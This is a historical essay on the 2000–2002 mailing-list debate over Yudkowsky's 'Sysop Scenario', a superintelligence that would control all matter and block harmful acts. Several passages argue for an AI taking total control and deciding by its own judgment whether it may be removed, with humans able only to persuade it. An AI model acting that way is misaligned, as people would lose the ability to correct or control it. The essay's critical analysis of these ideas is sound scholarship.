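# The Sysop Scenario debate, 2000–2002

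## What the Sysop Scenario proposed and why

The Sysop Scenario is a possible future that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, described and defended in 2000 and 2001. In it, a benevolent superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, controls the matter or computing hardware on which all other minds run. It gives the inhabitants almost anything they ask for and blocks only actions that would harm someone without their consent. Yudkowsky called this superintelligence a Sysop, short for "system operator". The word came from the early online world. *The Rise and Fall of Sysopdom*, a 1997 essay, used it for the people who ran discussion areas on networked computers, and already treated it as a relic. Members of two mailing lists argued over the scenario from 2000 to 2002, although Yudkowsky told one of the lists in December 2001 to consider it "junked".

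### The people and the lists

Yudkowsky was twenty when the debate began in 2000. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already laid out a route to the Singularity, by which he meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent, using each gain in the next redesign. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he saw himself in a race against nanotechnology. Machines that build things molecule by molecule could also build copies of themselves, and he thought a war fought with them was the most likely cause of human extinction. The plan called for a nonprofit to do the work, and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded for this purpose in July 2000. Much of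 his early writing there concerned Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose own goals are benevolent towards humans and other minds.

The older of the two lists belonged to the Extropians, whom *a double feature on the extropians* describes as techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians. Their movement grew around Max More and the magazine *Extropy*, which began in 1988 with a print run of 50. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* reports that More felt governments were holding research back. Yudkowsky was therefore proposing a single all-powerful guardian to an audience that distrusted central authority. Another member, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplied the general term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A Sysop would be a singleton, as would a sufficiently strong world government.

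The second list, SL4, took its name from "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised to measure how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Its members discussed the Singularity as a practical matter. In April 2001 Arctic Fox, a poster on the Extropians list, directed readers to the SL4 archive on the "sysopmind" domain.

### Den Otter's plan and Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky introduced the Sysop in response to a plan from D. den Otter, a regular on the Extropians list who cared above all about his own survival and did not want to leave it to an AI. In March 1999, when the two men were already arguing on the list, den Otter quoted Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, with nanotechnological war likely before 2015 and a seed AI not until 2020. Den Otter concluded that people needed a spacecraft. In another message that day, he added that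 a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he himself could transcend.

A year later, on 12 March 2000, Yudkowsky reopened the quarrel on the same list with *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000). This is the earliest known message to use "Sysop" for a superintelligence, but it resumed an exchange from some months before, so the usage may be older. Den Otter proposed that a group of people upload their minds to computers together, so that none of them got a head start. Yudkowsky replied that anything a group could trust a human to do in this plan, it could also build an AI to do.

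Yudkowsky and den Otter both believed that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, so Yudkowsky did not propose to coerce the AI. He reasoned that if all advanced minds end up with the same ultimate goals, nothing anyone does beforehand makes a difference. If they do not, a designer could give a mind "momentum", meaning instructions that it carries out for lack of anything better to do. Those instructions would include offering den Otter the chance to upload and upgrade himself, and denying the resulting "OtterMind" the chance to harm others. To carry out the second instruction, the Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than the OtterMind, and either keep stronger physical defences or stand between the OtterMind and the outside world. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI with such instructions was realistic before 2015, but uploading a thousand people simultaneously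 was not.

Den Otter gave more details of the rival plan in his reply of 13 March. After trials on rodents, dogs and monkeys, a "dumb" computer would run the uploading. Each participant might then leave in a self-sufficient capsule, so that any later conflict would take place in open space. He considered an AI with a mind of its own a last resort, and would accept a Sysop only temporarily, once uploading and escape had clearly failed.

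Yudkowsky's answer the same day contains the fullest version of his argument. He tried to show that den Otter's group would end up building a Sysop anyway:

1. A thousand people upload and grow into superintelligences on separate hardware. If the laws of physics give defence an absolute advantage over attack, they are all safe. Yudkowsky thought this extremely unlikely, given the historical trend in weapons.
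2. If attack has the advantage, they fight until one of them holds everything.
3. The prize is not worth the risk, since nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass.
4. They therefore want a peace treaty. They cannot make a human or an upload the judge, because nobody can see into such a mind well enough to trust it.
5. So they build a Sysop that stops them harming one another and divides the resources equally.

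If the uploaders would end up there anyway, there is little reason to take the longer route. Waiting also meant more human deaths, which Yudkowsky put at 150,000 a day, and a risk of war in the meantime. The fourth step is the most open to challenge. Yudkowsky's own list of points on which he and den Otter agreed included the claim that an AI's motivations are a coin-flip. On 18 March, den Otter asked why an AI should be preferred as the judge when neither humans nor evolving AIs can be trusted.

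### Sayke's three ways out

Another poster, who signed as "sayke", looked for a way to avoid the choice. Yudkowsky replied on 14 March, quoting the suggestions and addressing them one at a time.

Sayke would simply run away, and claimed Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky answered that leaving the planet would protect a person from China but not from a "Power", his word for a full superintelligence. Andromeda would not be far enough. In any case he expected to have a nanocomputer, and with it a seed AI, before anyone could leave. (He had nothing against space travel as such. In a message by Dan Fabulich the day before, he appears agreeing that people should pursue both it and AI, and worrying that den Otter wanted AI outlawed.)

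As a second idea, sayke proposed mutually assured destruction, in which everyone refrains from attacking because everyone can retaliate. Yudkowsky said it would not work for nanotechnology or for Minds. He gave no reason until the next day, when he told den Otter, who had made the same proposal, that a first strike might succeed and that the powers involved would be too extreme for anything to hold them in balance.

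The third suggestion was a very simple Sysop, an "upload manager" with no ambitions of its own. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build one. He argued that even Eurisko, a comparatively simple program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that rewrote its own rules, had kept working mostly because it could modify itself. He also told den Otter that an AI clever enough to be useful would see that it ought to become cleverer. His argument rested on one program and an intuition, and it did not persuade den Otter, who thought gradual uploading through neural implants was "just fancy neurosurgery" that smart humans could do with powerful but mindless computers.

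### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

The figures that dominated the rest of the thread first appear in the answer about running away. The argument there was that if a thousand people want to be Powers and fight it out, each has a 0.1% chance of winning, while a trusted Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, which is still higher. Within the hour Yudkowsky had put this to the whole list as a choice between two boxes, now giving the chances as "no more than" 0.1% and "at least" 30%. He wrote that talk of individuality and Big Brother was beside the point, and that one needed only to know which number was bigger. He later insisted that the right action was the same for the selfish and the altruistic.

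Sayke answered that morning with about 70% for uploading and at most 0.1% for a Sysop. Sayke admitted making up the numbers and asked where Yudkowsky had got his. Den Otter asked the same on 15 March. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air" and that the 0.1% followed from symmetry and from there being only one chance of success.

The 300-fold ratio compares a guess, the 30% chance given for the Sysop, with a calculated 0.1% chance for each contestant. The calculation assumes a thousand contestants, all equally likely to win, and exactly one survivor. In a group of ten, each member's chance would be 10%, a third of the Sysop's. Den Otter did expect a much smaller group. In his long message of 26 March, Yudkowsky replied that a smaller group would be less likely to get the technology in the first place, which is fair but separate from the symmetry argument.

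The possibility of a truce matters more. Suppose the thousand uploads have a probability *t* of settling into a lasting peace, and otherwise fight until one is left. Each then survives with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)/1000. If *t* is one in a thousand, the uploader's chance of survival doubles and the ratio halves to 150. If *t* is about 30%, the two plans are equal.

Yudkowsky conceded more here than his boxes suggest. In his message of 26 March, he granted that a stable stand-off between finished superintelligences was physically plausible, and put the probability of stability at 20–40%. But he denied that anyone could get that far. He argued that self-improvement accelerates itself, so a thousand people would not stay in step, and the first to learn to rewrite their own source code would become the one Power. He called this the "Highlander Scenario" and treated it as the default. The disagreement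 then depends on the chance that the group reaches superintelligence together. If the chance of a truce after that is 30%, even a 10% chance of arriving together lowers the ratio from 300 to about 10. The ratio stays near 300 only if the chance of arriving together is well below one in 300. Yudkowsky may have been right that it was, but he offered an engineering judgement and no estimate of that chance.

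By then he had also widened the 30% estimate for the Sysop to 10–70%. Den Otter found this range somewhat optimistic but "reasonable enough", and claimed the same range for a truce among uploads. He had earlier objected that a figure taken from thin air could just as well be below 0.1%.

Yudkowsky described the Sysop as a 10–70% chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, and uploading as a chance of between 0.0000001% and 0.1% of getting 10⁵⁶. On these figures, uploading has the higher expected number of particles, even at the bottom of its range. His conclusion in favor of the Sysop holds only if, as he believed, matter beyond a generous share adds almost nothing to a life. He had asked den Otter to choose between a certain six-billionth of the Solar System and a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it. Den Otter took the certain share but complained that the odds were rigged, saying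 his real competitors were a small technical and financial elite, most of whom did not grasp what they were working on.

### The Sysop in *Creating Friendly AI*

The scenario next appears, in a more careful form, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the Singularity Institute's main early publication, dated 15 June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* covers it in about ten of its roughly 280 pages: a passage near the beginning, half of an interlude called "Of Transition Guides and Sysops", a remark in the policy chapter and a glossary entry. The word "Sysop" does not appear in the list of frequently asked questions.

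The scenario begins with a Transition Guide, a Friendly seed AI that has reached superintelligence, has developed nanotechnology or whatever other tools it needs, and sees humanity safely through the Singularity. It might then build a Sysop or turn itself into one. Yudkowsky defines the Sysop as a superintelligence that serves as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and in the glossary calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines and offer everyone alive a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying behind on "Old Earth". In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that if the Sysop divided the Solar System afresh at every birth, humanity could clone itself into poverty within seconds. He suggests dividing it once and requiring that each new citizen (a mind whose rights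 the Sysop protects) receive a minimum of living space at its creation.

Yudkowsky's reasons had also changed. He argued against the world of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as uploads in many independent "polises", each with its own operating system. If attack beats defence in such a world, then as new superintelligences are created, one will eventually be an aggressor that swallows everyone unprotected. Even if each carries only a 1% risk, the chance that 300 in a row are harmless is about 5%. If defence beats attack, the result may be worse. A ruling class could create and torture trillions of victims inside a polis, and nobody outside could stop it. In March 2000, Yudkowsky had allowed that strong defences would leave everyone safe. The second case closes this gap in his argument, because such defences would protect den Otter and his peers but not anyone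 at the mercy of one of them.

Yudkowsky called the discussion "technically" a side issue, with no role in what programmers should teach an AI directly. In March 2000 he had urged the Extropians to support making a Sysop Mind. Now he wrote that a Friendly AI's programmers do not get to decide whether a Sysop is a good idea. The AI would decide, from its moral principles and from facts that humans might not yet have. He thought it would probably choose a Sysop, but called this a personal opinion. He said he would change his mind given proof that neither the ace of spades nor the hell polis was a real danger, or that a Sysop would not help. He also listed claims that, if true, would oblige a Friendly AI to leave many independent civilisations in place, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket. He classed all of these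 claims as factual. That is plausible for the claim about eggs in one basket, but less so for another on the list, that imposing any one underlying moral rule is morally unacceptable, because it is not obvious that any observation could settle it. He closed the interlude by admitting that all of it might be as wrong as the best guesses anyone could have made a million years ago.

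## How the Sysop would block harm, and what that would do to freedom

Yudkowsky left the AI to decide whether to become a Sysop, but he described what living under one would be like. Much of the description comes from messages sent to the Extropians list on 15 March 2001. Robert Bradbury, a regular on the list, had asked how anyone could know or control what other people did with their "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky answered that people would own and control their computronium, but through the "Sysop API". An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program can make of the system it runs on. If a request would violate a citizen's rights, the Sysop would return an API error.

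### One action, step by step

Suppose a citizen wants to turn a block of matter that she owns into a laser.

1. She gives the order. The block is what Yudkowsky called SysopMatter. It looks and behaves like any other matter, but the Sysop controls it.
2. The Sysop works out whether the action would harm a citizen who has not consented.
3. If it would not, she gets her laser and notices nothing unusual.
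4. If she is aiming the laser at her neighbour's house, the Sysop refuses. In a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky has her interface to the outside world report an "illegal operation".

He admitted in the footnote that this was "an incredibly anthropomorphic way of putting it" and sounded like a child's fantasy. He wanted only to show that an all-powerful mind need not meddle. Communities might run their own virtual operating systems, called "Sysop skins", but the Sysop underneath would still step in if someone used a skin to create and abuse another mind. It would also keep an unobtrusive presence on Old Earth, in case someone there built an AI on a home computer to torment it.

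In step 4, the Sysop refuses before anyone fires the laser, so it has to act on a forecast of what the citizen is about to do as well as a rule about what she may do.

### Harm, consent and citizenship

The rule was loosely defined. On 15 March, Yudkowsky spoke of zapping or torturing people and of violating "citizenship rights", but did not list the rights. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute gave the Extropians a much broader version on 3 August 2001, writing that people would be absolutely free except that "they can't mess with anyone who doesn't want to be messed with". Building a tower that blocks a neighbour's sunlight might well count as messing with him, though it does not zap or torture him. On SL4 that December, Jeff Bone similarly complained that "safe" is a subjective value judgement.

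Yudkowsky illustrated his rules on consent with a fan who wants to live in a simulated world as Buffy, the television vampire slayer. The fan may take on Buffy's personality and memories, but must remember enough of the outside world to keep giving informed consent, because the real Buffy would never agree to be stuck in her horrible world. Yudkowsky allowed a simulation in which the person knows nothing of the outside only if the simulated personality would itself consent and would be willing to take the old memories back afterwards. He thought he was one of the few historical figures who might meet both conditions.

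Yudkowsky did not specify what separates a citizen from a mere program. Such gaps were partly deliberate. In an exchange on the Extropians list about how to define friendliness, he said that he needed to get only its structure right, and that the AI had to get the content right. He had told the same list on 14 September 2000 that worries about a Sysop misreading its instructions belonged to a general problem of common sense, which an AI would meet long before anyone gave it a solar system to run, perhaps when its programmers tried to teach it to count to three. His argument gives reason to expect early warning of crude mistakes, but it helps less with the sunlight question, on which sensible people disagree.

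### The Standing Challenge

Half an hour after Yudkowsky's message about the API, Gordon Worley (2001) objected in *Sysop vs. Liberty* that the Sysop would tell him what he could not do with his own computronium, built by his own nanobots. He blamed most of history's troubles on people controlling resources that did not belong to them, and he thought superintelligences would be clever and quick enough to make anarchy work. He preferred living free at the risk of destruction to living safely in a cage, but conceded that either would be better than the present, which he called a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

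Yudkowsky responded that afternoon with what he called his Standing Challenge. Jim Fehlinger, another list member, quoted it as a challenge to "name one concrete thing that you should be able to do" but that a Sysop would forbid. An intangible quality such as "having nanobots fully under my control" did not count, so people had to say what they wanted to do with the nanobots. Yudkowsky maintained that the Sysop involved no loss of freedom.

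In a deliberately nasty example, Bradbury proposed to manufacture a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky called this "probably child abuse, but I'm not sure". He imagined a woman who had come, without coercion or false beliefs, to accept being copied, modified, used and erased if it made someone a little happier. He thought Bradbury could borrow a copy of her without doing anything wrong. This replaces the false memory with real consent, but the consent comes from a different person. Once Bradbury has modified the copy, she may no longer agree with the original woman, and the rule for Buffy would require the copy's own continuing consent.

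Justin Corwin's case was closer to ordinary research. He wanted to settle a minor point in game theory by simulating some minds at or slightly below human level. Most of them would get hurt, and at the end he would reclaim the matter they ran on, which would kill them. Yudkowsky asked whether Corwin would like to discover that he was a model in someone's imagination, with no rights. Corwin could not run the simulation in enough detail to create citizens, so he would have to think about the problem more abstractly. Yudkowsky did not expect that to be a difficulty. He gave no reason, and answering some questions about how minds behave may require simulating minds. Still, researchers already accept that they may not kill people to settle a point in game theory, and if the simulated minds are people, Corwin has lost nothing he was entitled to. Yudkowsky did not address the harder part of the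 case, which is how to treat minds "a little less than human level".

Both entries name a concrete act that a Sysop would probably forbid. Neither wins, because a winning entry must name something that a person *should* be able to do. A Sysop that judges correctly forbids only what people should not do, so nobody can win unless the Sysop makes a mistake. Yudkowsky came close to saying this when a poster called Emlyn pointed out that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid. He replied that the issue was how far one expected the Sysop to make these decisions correctly. The Challenge therefore cannot reassure anyone who doubts that the Sysop would decide correctly.

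### Leaving

Corwin also asked why he could not leave if the Sysop annoyed him. Yudkowsky had told sayke a year earlier that no distance was great enough. This time he answered that Corwin could go wherever he liked, provided nobody had already settled Centauri or made it a tourist reserve, but that he would take the Sysop with him. Corwin would have to build his starship out of matter from the Solar System, all of which would be SysopMatter. Corwin himself would probably be SysopMatter too, although an unmodified biological body might safely be free of it. Anything he built on arrival would come from SysopMatter tools, which would make more SysopMatter.

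Fehlinger worried that a Sysop might change in some unforeseen way over an endless future. He asked whether one person could take direct control of his own computronium, fork off a new universe and leave the Sysop for good. He also asked whether two friends could leave together, and whether all the Sysop's clients could unanimously decide to abandon it.

Yudkowsky quoted the three questions at the end of his reply but did not answer them. He did describe what would happen in a catastrophe like the one in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a simulated world breaks down. If something broke the Sysop Scenario, he said, the superintelligence would conclude that acting as a Sysop was no longer friendly, and would stop. People could then leave in a lifeboat, free of the Sysop. Torture and child abuse might return to the universe, but the alternative would be extinction.

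His other arguments suggest what the answers would be in normal times. A person who leaves by himself harms nobody by going, but once outside he could create minds and torture them, as in the hell polis. Two friends could each accept the risk that the other might turn violent, but their consent would not cover any minds they might create and harm. Even a unanimous vote includes only minds that already exist. If Yudkowsky was right about why a Sysop is needed, the Sysop would have grounds to refuse all three requests.

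The lone traveller is therefore the best answer anyone gave to the Standing Challenge. She wants to live alone in a universe of her own and never create another mind, which is a concrete request that hurts no one. The Sysop could safely agree only if it could predict her conduct for as long as she lived. Fehlinger had remarked that forever is a long time for a Sysop to stay reliable, and the same concern applies to the traveller.

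Fehlinger's third question came up again on the Extropians list in August. A poster who signed as "Reason" argued that a society is not truly libertarian unless its members are free to destroy it. Brian Atkins replied that people could still get rid of the Sysop, but only by convincing it that this was "the most Friendly action". On that account, a unanimous vote would count only as evidence, and the Sysop would decide how much weight to give it.

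### How many children?

The Sysop would also have to deal with population growth, which came up on the Extropians list in September 2000. Eugene Leitl asked how long abundance could last, since the Solar System does not contain that many atoms. Samantha Atkins answered that nanotechnology would probably make most physical goods abundant on Earth within four or five decades. Yudkowsky sided with Leitl, arguing that minds running a million or a billion times faster than ours, some of which still wanted children, could use up the Solar System within hours. On 13 September, he proposed an early version of the minimum living space that he later put into *Creating Friendly AI*. Each child would need enough computing resources to run a reasonably sized mind at a reasonable speed until the Big Crunch, a possible final collapse of the universe.

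Suppose ten founders share 1,000 units of computing resources, 100 each, and the minimum for a child is 20. A founder who keeps 20 units to live on can have four children. If she has two children instead and gives them 40 units each, each of them can have one child. Either way, the family stops at five people, and the population stops at 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50. In general, the cap is the total stock of resources divided by the minimum.

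Suppose that, without the rule, a population of 10 doubles every 20 years of subjective time. If its members live a million times faster than normal, those 20 years pass in about ten and a half minutes. After ten doublings, which take about an hour and three-quarters, there are 10,240 people with less than a tenth of a unit each.

Samantha Atkins objected the next day that physical reproduction has physical speed limits, so nobody could produce trillions of people in a few hours. She also expected people to find more interesting things to do, and thought many would want bodies in the outside world. Her point about speed holds for bodies, but an uploaded mind can copy itself onto existing hardware. Leitl argued in the same thread that beings that make imperfect copies of themselves from limited resources will always compete. On that view, it does not help much if most people lose interest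 in having children, because the descendants of those who still want them will outnumber everyone else.

The rule still limits freedom, and it prevents acts much less obviously wrong than Corwin's or Bradbury's. In the example, the Sysop would stop a woman from having a child with 19 units. If a mind could barely run on one unit, the Sysop would allow only 50 people where 1,000 were physically possible. The limit would also affect generations unequally, since a person born with exactly 20 units could never have a child unless somebody gave her more.

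This rule is hard to justify as preventing harm that people haven't consented to. Once the Solar System has been divided up, the neighbours keep their shares however many children the woman has. The child cannot consent to being poor, but would otherwise not exist. Yudkowsky's stated aim was to keep standards of living from ever dropping unacceptably, which is sensible for a government but goes beyond stopping people from hurting one another. If the rule were needed, the Sysop would be setting economic policy, though by June 2001 Yudkowsky allowed that new computing power might be so plentiful that nobody would need it.

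### Leitl's objection to perfect enforcement

On 20 May 2002, again on the Extropians list, Leitl called the people living under a Sysop its "serfs". On 9 June he explained that his chief objection was to how a Sysop would enforce its rules, whatever they were. "Absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", he wrote, regardless of the nature of the deity. He argued that when human beings enforce a consensus, none of them is omnipotent, and the consensus can adapt. He expected a fixed, absolutely enforced consensus to end in stagnation.

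Yudkowsky asked whether, if the Sysop's limits were intrinsically evil, the laws of physics were too. He saw no moral difference between giving someone an API error for pointing a gun at him and threatening that person with life in prison. The only difference he saw was that the error works better and causes less fear and pain. He argued that modern societies already try to outlaw slavery, and that it was hard to see why succeeding would be worse. He also said that society and physics left him far fewer choices than he would have inside a friendly singleton.

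Yudkowsky is plainly right that prison comes too late to help someone who has been shot. But his example of slavery also counts against him. Before the Civil War, United States law required people to return escaped slaves. Some people broke the law by hiding them, which perfect enforcement would have made impossible. Being able to break a law gives people some protection against it, so a mistaken rule does more damage the better it is enforced. This does not establish Leitl's claim that absolute enforcement is evil whatever the rules, and he offered little argument for that claim beyond the fear of stagnation. Yudkowsky's defence was that a Friendly AI would be able to recognise a good argument against its own rules, including Leitl's if it was one. That defence again depends on the Sysop's judgement.

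The two men also weighed different things. Leitl accepted that in his preferred future, people who chose not to upload might become what he called "godfood". He said they would have made an informed choice without coercion, although there would probably be casualties. Yudkowsky thought this position was morally defensible but the outcome would be very bad.

Leitl and Yudkowsky agreed about one kind of enforcement. Leitl distinguished a hard block, which physically stops an action, from a soft block, which adjusts a person's planning so that the action never occurs to them. He said the difference did not matter at his level of description. Yudkowsky said the hard block seemed fine to him but the soft one was "entirely evil".

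Corwin's experiment makes that line hard to maintain. An uploaded mind's thoughts are operations on the Sysop's hardware. A powerful enough mind might imagine a person in such detail that the imagined person was conscious, a possibility Yudkowsky had used against Corwin when he asked Corwin to picture being a model in someone's imagination. To protect that imagined person, the Sysop would have to stop a thought. Refusing to run a thought is different from rewriting the thinker's wishes, as Yudkowsky could reply, but the Sysop would still be checking what people think as well as what they do.

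### A master who never interferes

Yudkowsky asked for acts in the Standing Challenge, so every entry was one. He treated freedom as a list of things a person can do, and the Sysop does very well by that measure. It would remove torture, murder and a few more unusual acts from the list, and add almost everything that present technology and society prevent.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different account in *Republicanism* (1997), where he defines freedom as non-domination. On this account, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets her do anything she likes. She may be able to do as much as a free woman, but only because her master continues to allow it. Pettit thinks a law can restrict people's choices without dominating them if they have effective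 control over those who make and enforce it.

The debaters did not argue in Pettit's terms, and applying his account to the Sysop is a later reading. Bradbury came closest in a post to the Extropians list on 5 December 2001. He contrasted a future in which everyone evolves as fast as they choose with one in which this depends on an overlord "being willing to grant favors". Yudkowsky replied the next day that this description assumed a less than 100% chance of the overlord granting the favour, and that a Sysop would not behave like a tribal chief who grants favours to gain something in return or for the pleasure of meddling.

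That answers a worry about how often the Sysop would refuse, but Pettit's objection would remain even if the probability were exactly 100%, since the kindly master may also be completely predictable. Pettit's test is whether the people under the Sysop control it. By Brian Atkins's account they could only try to persuade it, so they are dominated, however well it treats them. The Standing Challenge could not have revealed this, because Yudkowsky had excluded intangible qualities, and being free of a master is one. Worley's complaint about his own nanobots, which the Challenge dismissed, is better understood as a complaint about domination than as a demand for one more thing to do.

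A defender of the Sysop could reply that only an agent can dominate, and that a mind whose motives were as fixed and impartial as physical law might be more like part of the environment than a master. They could also reply that the Sysop would end domination among the citizens themselves, since nobody could rule a hell polis. Someone who cares about non-domination could reasonably accept one well-behaved master to be rid of all the others, especially if the arrangement were temporary. Yudkowsky later imagined a similar arrangement in *What I Think, If Not Why*, in which a beneficial superintelligence sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when it is no longer needed. The superintelligence would still be the one to decide when it was no longer needed.

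## Could a Sysop watch and protect everyone?

Some critics doubted that a Sysop could do its job, though those who worried about freedom mostly assumed it could. The most detailed technical attack was Leitl's (2000) *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, a message to the Extropians list on 18 September. He was answering a forwarded message with the same title, in which Yudkowsky (2000) argued that protecting the world from runaway nanotechnology depended more on enforcement than on clever ideas. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could enforce protection better than the EarthWeb, an imagined network of human experts, because it could invent technology quickly and use it with a single set of motives. Leitl replied with questions and asked for proof, with "no handwaving please".

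### Leitl's questions

Leitl first asked how anyone could predict what a self-improving mind would become when its complexity would grow by many orders of magnitude. He also asked how one piece of code could formally predict what another would do in all circumstances. He said this meant that neither the builders nor the AI itself could tell what the AI would do.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying he did not propose to make formal predictions of any kind. He could not predict the behaviour of every molecule in a skyscraper, or say exactly which buildings count as skyscrapers, but he could tell a skyscraper from a hut. Similarly, he thought that if an AI was built in the middle of the range of friendly minds, quibbles about where that range ends would not matter.

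Matt Gingell restated the dispute on the list that night by picturing every possible mind as a point, paired with the point for the successor it would design. Yudkowsky seemed to believe that friendly minds form a solid region and that a mind starting near the centre never leaves it. Leitl seemed to believe that the friendly and unfriendly regions are so tangled that a rounding error could decide where the AI ends up. Gingell, a self-described pessimist, leaned towards Leitl. The skyscraper comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands a formal definition of friendliness, but skyscrapers do not design their successors, so it gives no reason to expect an AI's successors to stay friendly. The next day, Samantha Atkins asked for the details of the design that would keep them friendly.

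Leitl also doubted that programmers could write a seed AI without evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to programs and keep the ones that work best. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI could test millions of intelligent changes instead. Gingell pointed out that this assumes a seed AI already exists.

The questions about distance were harder to dismiss. Leitl asked how a single mind could settle events light-minutes or light-years apart. If it had many nodes, he asked, what would the others do when one made a decision they thought wrong? Yudkowsky replied that Leitl was confusing the layout of a computer with the coherence of a mind. He no more expected distant nodes to have conflicting motives than to discover different laws of arithmetic. Samantha Atkins asked whether this addressed the question. She suspected Yudkowsky of assuming an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent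 mind would accept.

Light takes about 8.3 minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. A mind running a million times faster than ours, a speed Yudkowsky had suggested that month, would wait about 32 subjective years for a reply to a question sent over that distance. That is too long to wait for permission to build a laser, so the nearest node would have to decide alone. It usually could, and only a node beside the laser could stop a shot anyway, since no warning can outrun the beam. Problems would arise if two nodes, light-hours apart, each allowed a different citizen to claim the same asteroid. Dividing up the Solar System in advance, as Yudkowsky later suggested, would prevent many such clashes. His comparison with arithmetic is weaker on matters of judgement. Nodes that begin as exact copies may come to disagree about whether a tower that blocks sunlight harms the neighbours, because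 each will have learned from different cases.

Finally, Leitl asked how many operations the Sysop would need to sample every course that society might take and pick the best of all possible worlds. Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed this. A Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights" was the best possible world that *he* could attempt to create. He asked Leitl to explain what the Sysop was supposed to be predicting, and why it needed to. (The following June, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky did write of attaining "the best of all possible worlds" within physical law and individual rights, but as a result he hoped for and not as an instruction.)

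This is a strong answer to the question about society's futures, because a referee can enforce the rules of chess without finding the best move. But a Sysop would still have to recognise when someone was breaking a rule, and Anders Sandberg argued the following summer that even this might be impossible.

### Sandberg's dilemma

On 3 August 2001, Brian Atkins told the Extropians list that a single "Blight", the hostile superintelligence in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, would be enough to wipe everyone out. He asked what stable state there could be apart from a Sysop or total death. Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, replied that "stable states are dead states". He thought there were probably undecidable threats, which no finite amount of computation could show to be dangerous or safe. If so, the Sysop would have to either let some of these threats through or confine people to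 the small range of technology and culture that it could check, which went against much of what transhumanists wanted. Sandberg added that the Sysop might stumble on a disaster while searching for threats, and that the disaster might kill everyone because the Sysop had kept people from dispersing.

A question is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case, however long it runs. In 1936, Alan Turing proved this of the question whether a computer program will ever stop. A similar argument works for harm:

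1. Suppose the Sysop has a checker that can examine any program and always say correctly whether it will ever fire a laser at somebody.
2. A citizen writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code.
3. If the checker answers "safe", the program fires the laser. If the checker answers "harmful", the program shuts down without firing.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

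The obstacle is not ignorance of how the program works. As one contributor to the Extropians list had pointed out on 29 November 2000, somebody could know the rules of the Game of Life perfectly and still be unable to predict whether a given pattern will settle down. (The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules.)

Brian Atkins asked Sandberg for an example. He argued that the Sysop could simulate anything it met to find out what that thing would do, unless it was "bigger" than the Sysop itself. But even a small program can run too long to simulate in full. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and in 2001 nobody had proved or refuted it. A program of a few lines could test one even number after another and fire a laser if it found an exception. If the Sysop simulated a billion steps of this program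 and found no exception, it still would not know whether the program would fire the laser later.

Atkins could have correctly replied that a machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a large enough Sysop could in principle settle every such question about it. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Simulation also raises the same problem as Corwin's experiment on simulated minds, because the Sysop might have to torture somebody to find out whether a program does.

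Sandberg's dilemma nevertheless has a third way out, which neither man described. A Sysop that controls the matter can let the Goldbach program run and block the shot if the program tries to fire. It therefore doesn't need to predict perfectly what every program will do, which undecidability makes impossible. Ordinary operating systems already work this way. They block a program's attempt to access another program's memory, without having to prove beforehand that it will never try. The Sysop would block the laser in *Creating Friendly AI* in the same way.

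This works best when the Sysop can recognise a harmful step as somebody takes it. But a citizen might publish a harmless-looking idea that leads others into disaster years later, or release two substances that are dangerous only in combination. By the time the harm is obvious, it may be too late to block, so the Sysop would need to forecast it after all. Suffering inside a computation is also difficult to prevent, because the program sends out no request that the Sysop could refuse, and the Sysop has to recognise when a calculation becomes a person. In cases like these, the Sysop still faces Sandberg's choice between restriction and risk.

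### The cost of watching

Sandberg's second objection does not depend on undecidability. He wrote that enlightened despots make bad rulers because they would need accurate information about everybody's preferences and cannot get it. A Sysop would have to handle about as much information as the whole society processes. It would also become a large part of that society, adding to the activity it had to watch. Whenever anything else grew more complex, the Sysop would have to grow too. Either growth would stop, or society would spend most of its resources monitoring itself.

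Brian Atkins answered that the Sysop's intelligence needed to be only as complex as that of the most complex entity it protected. It would have to evaluate each new thing once and would then store the "recipe". It could also spread copies of itself as its territory grew. He expected the Sysop to be a steady background expense of living in society, like electricity or government.

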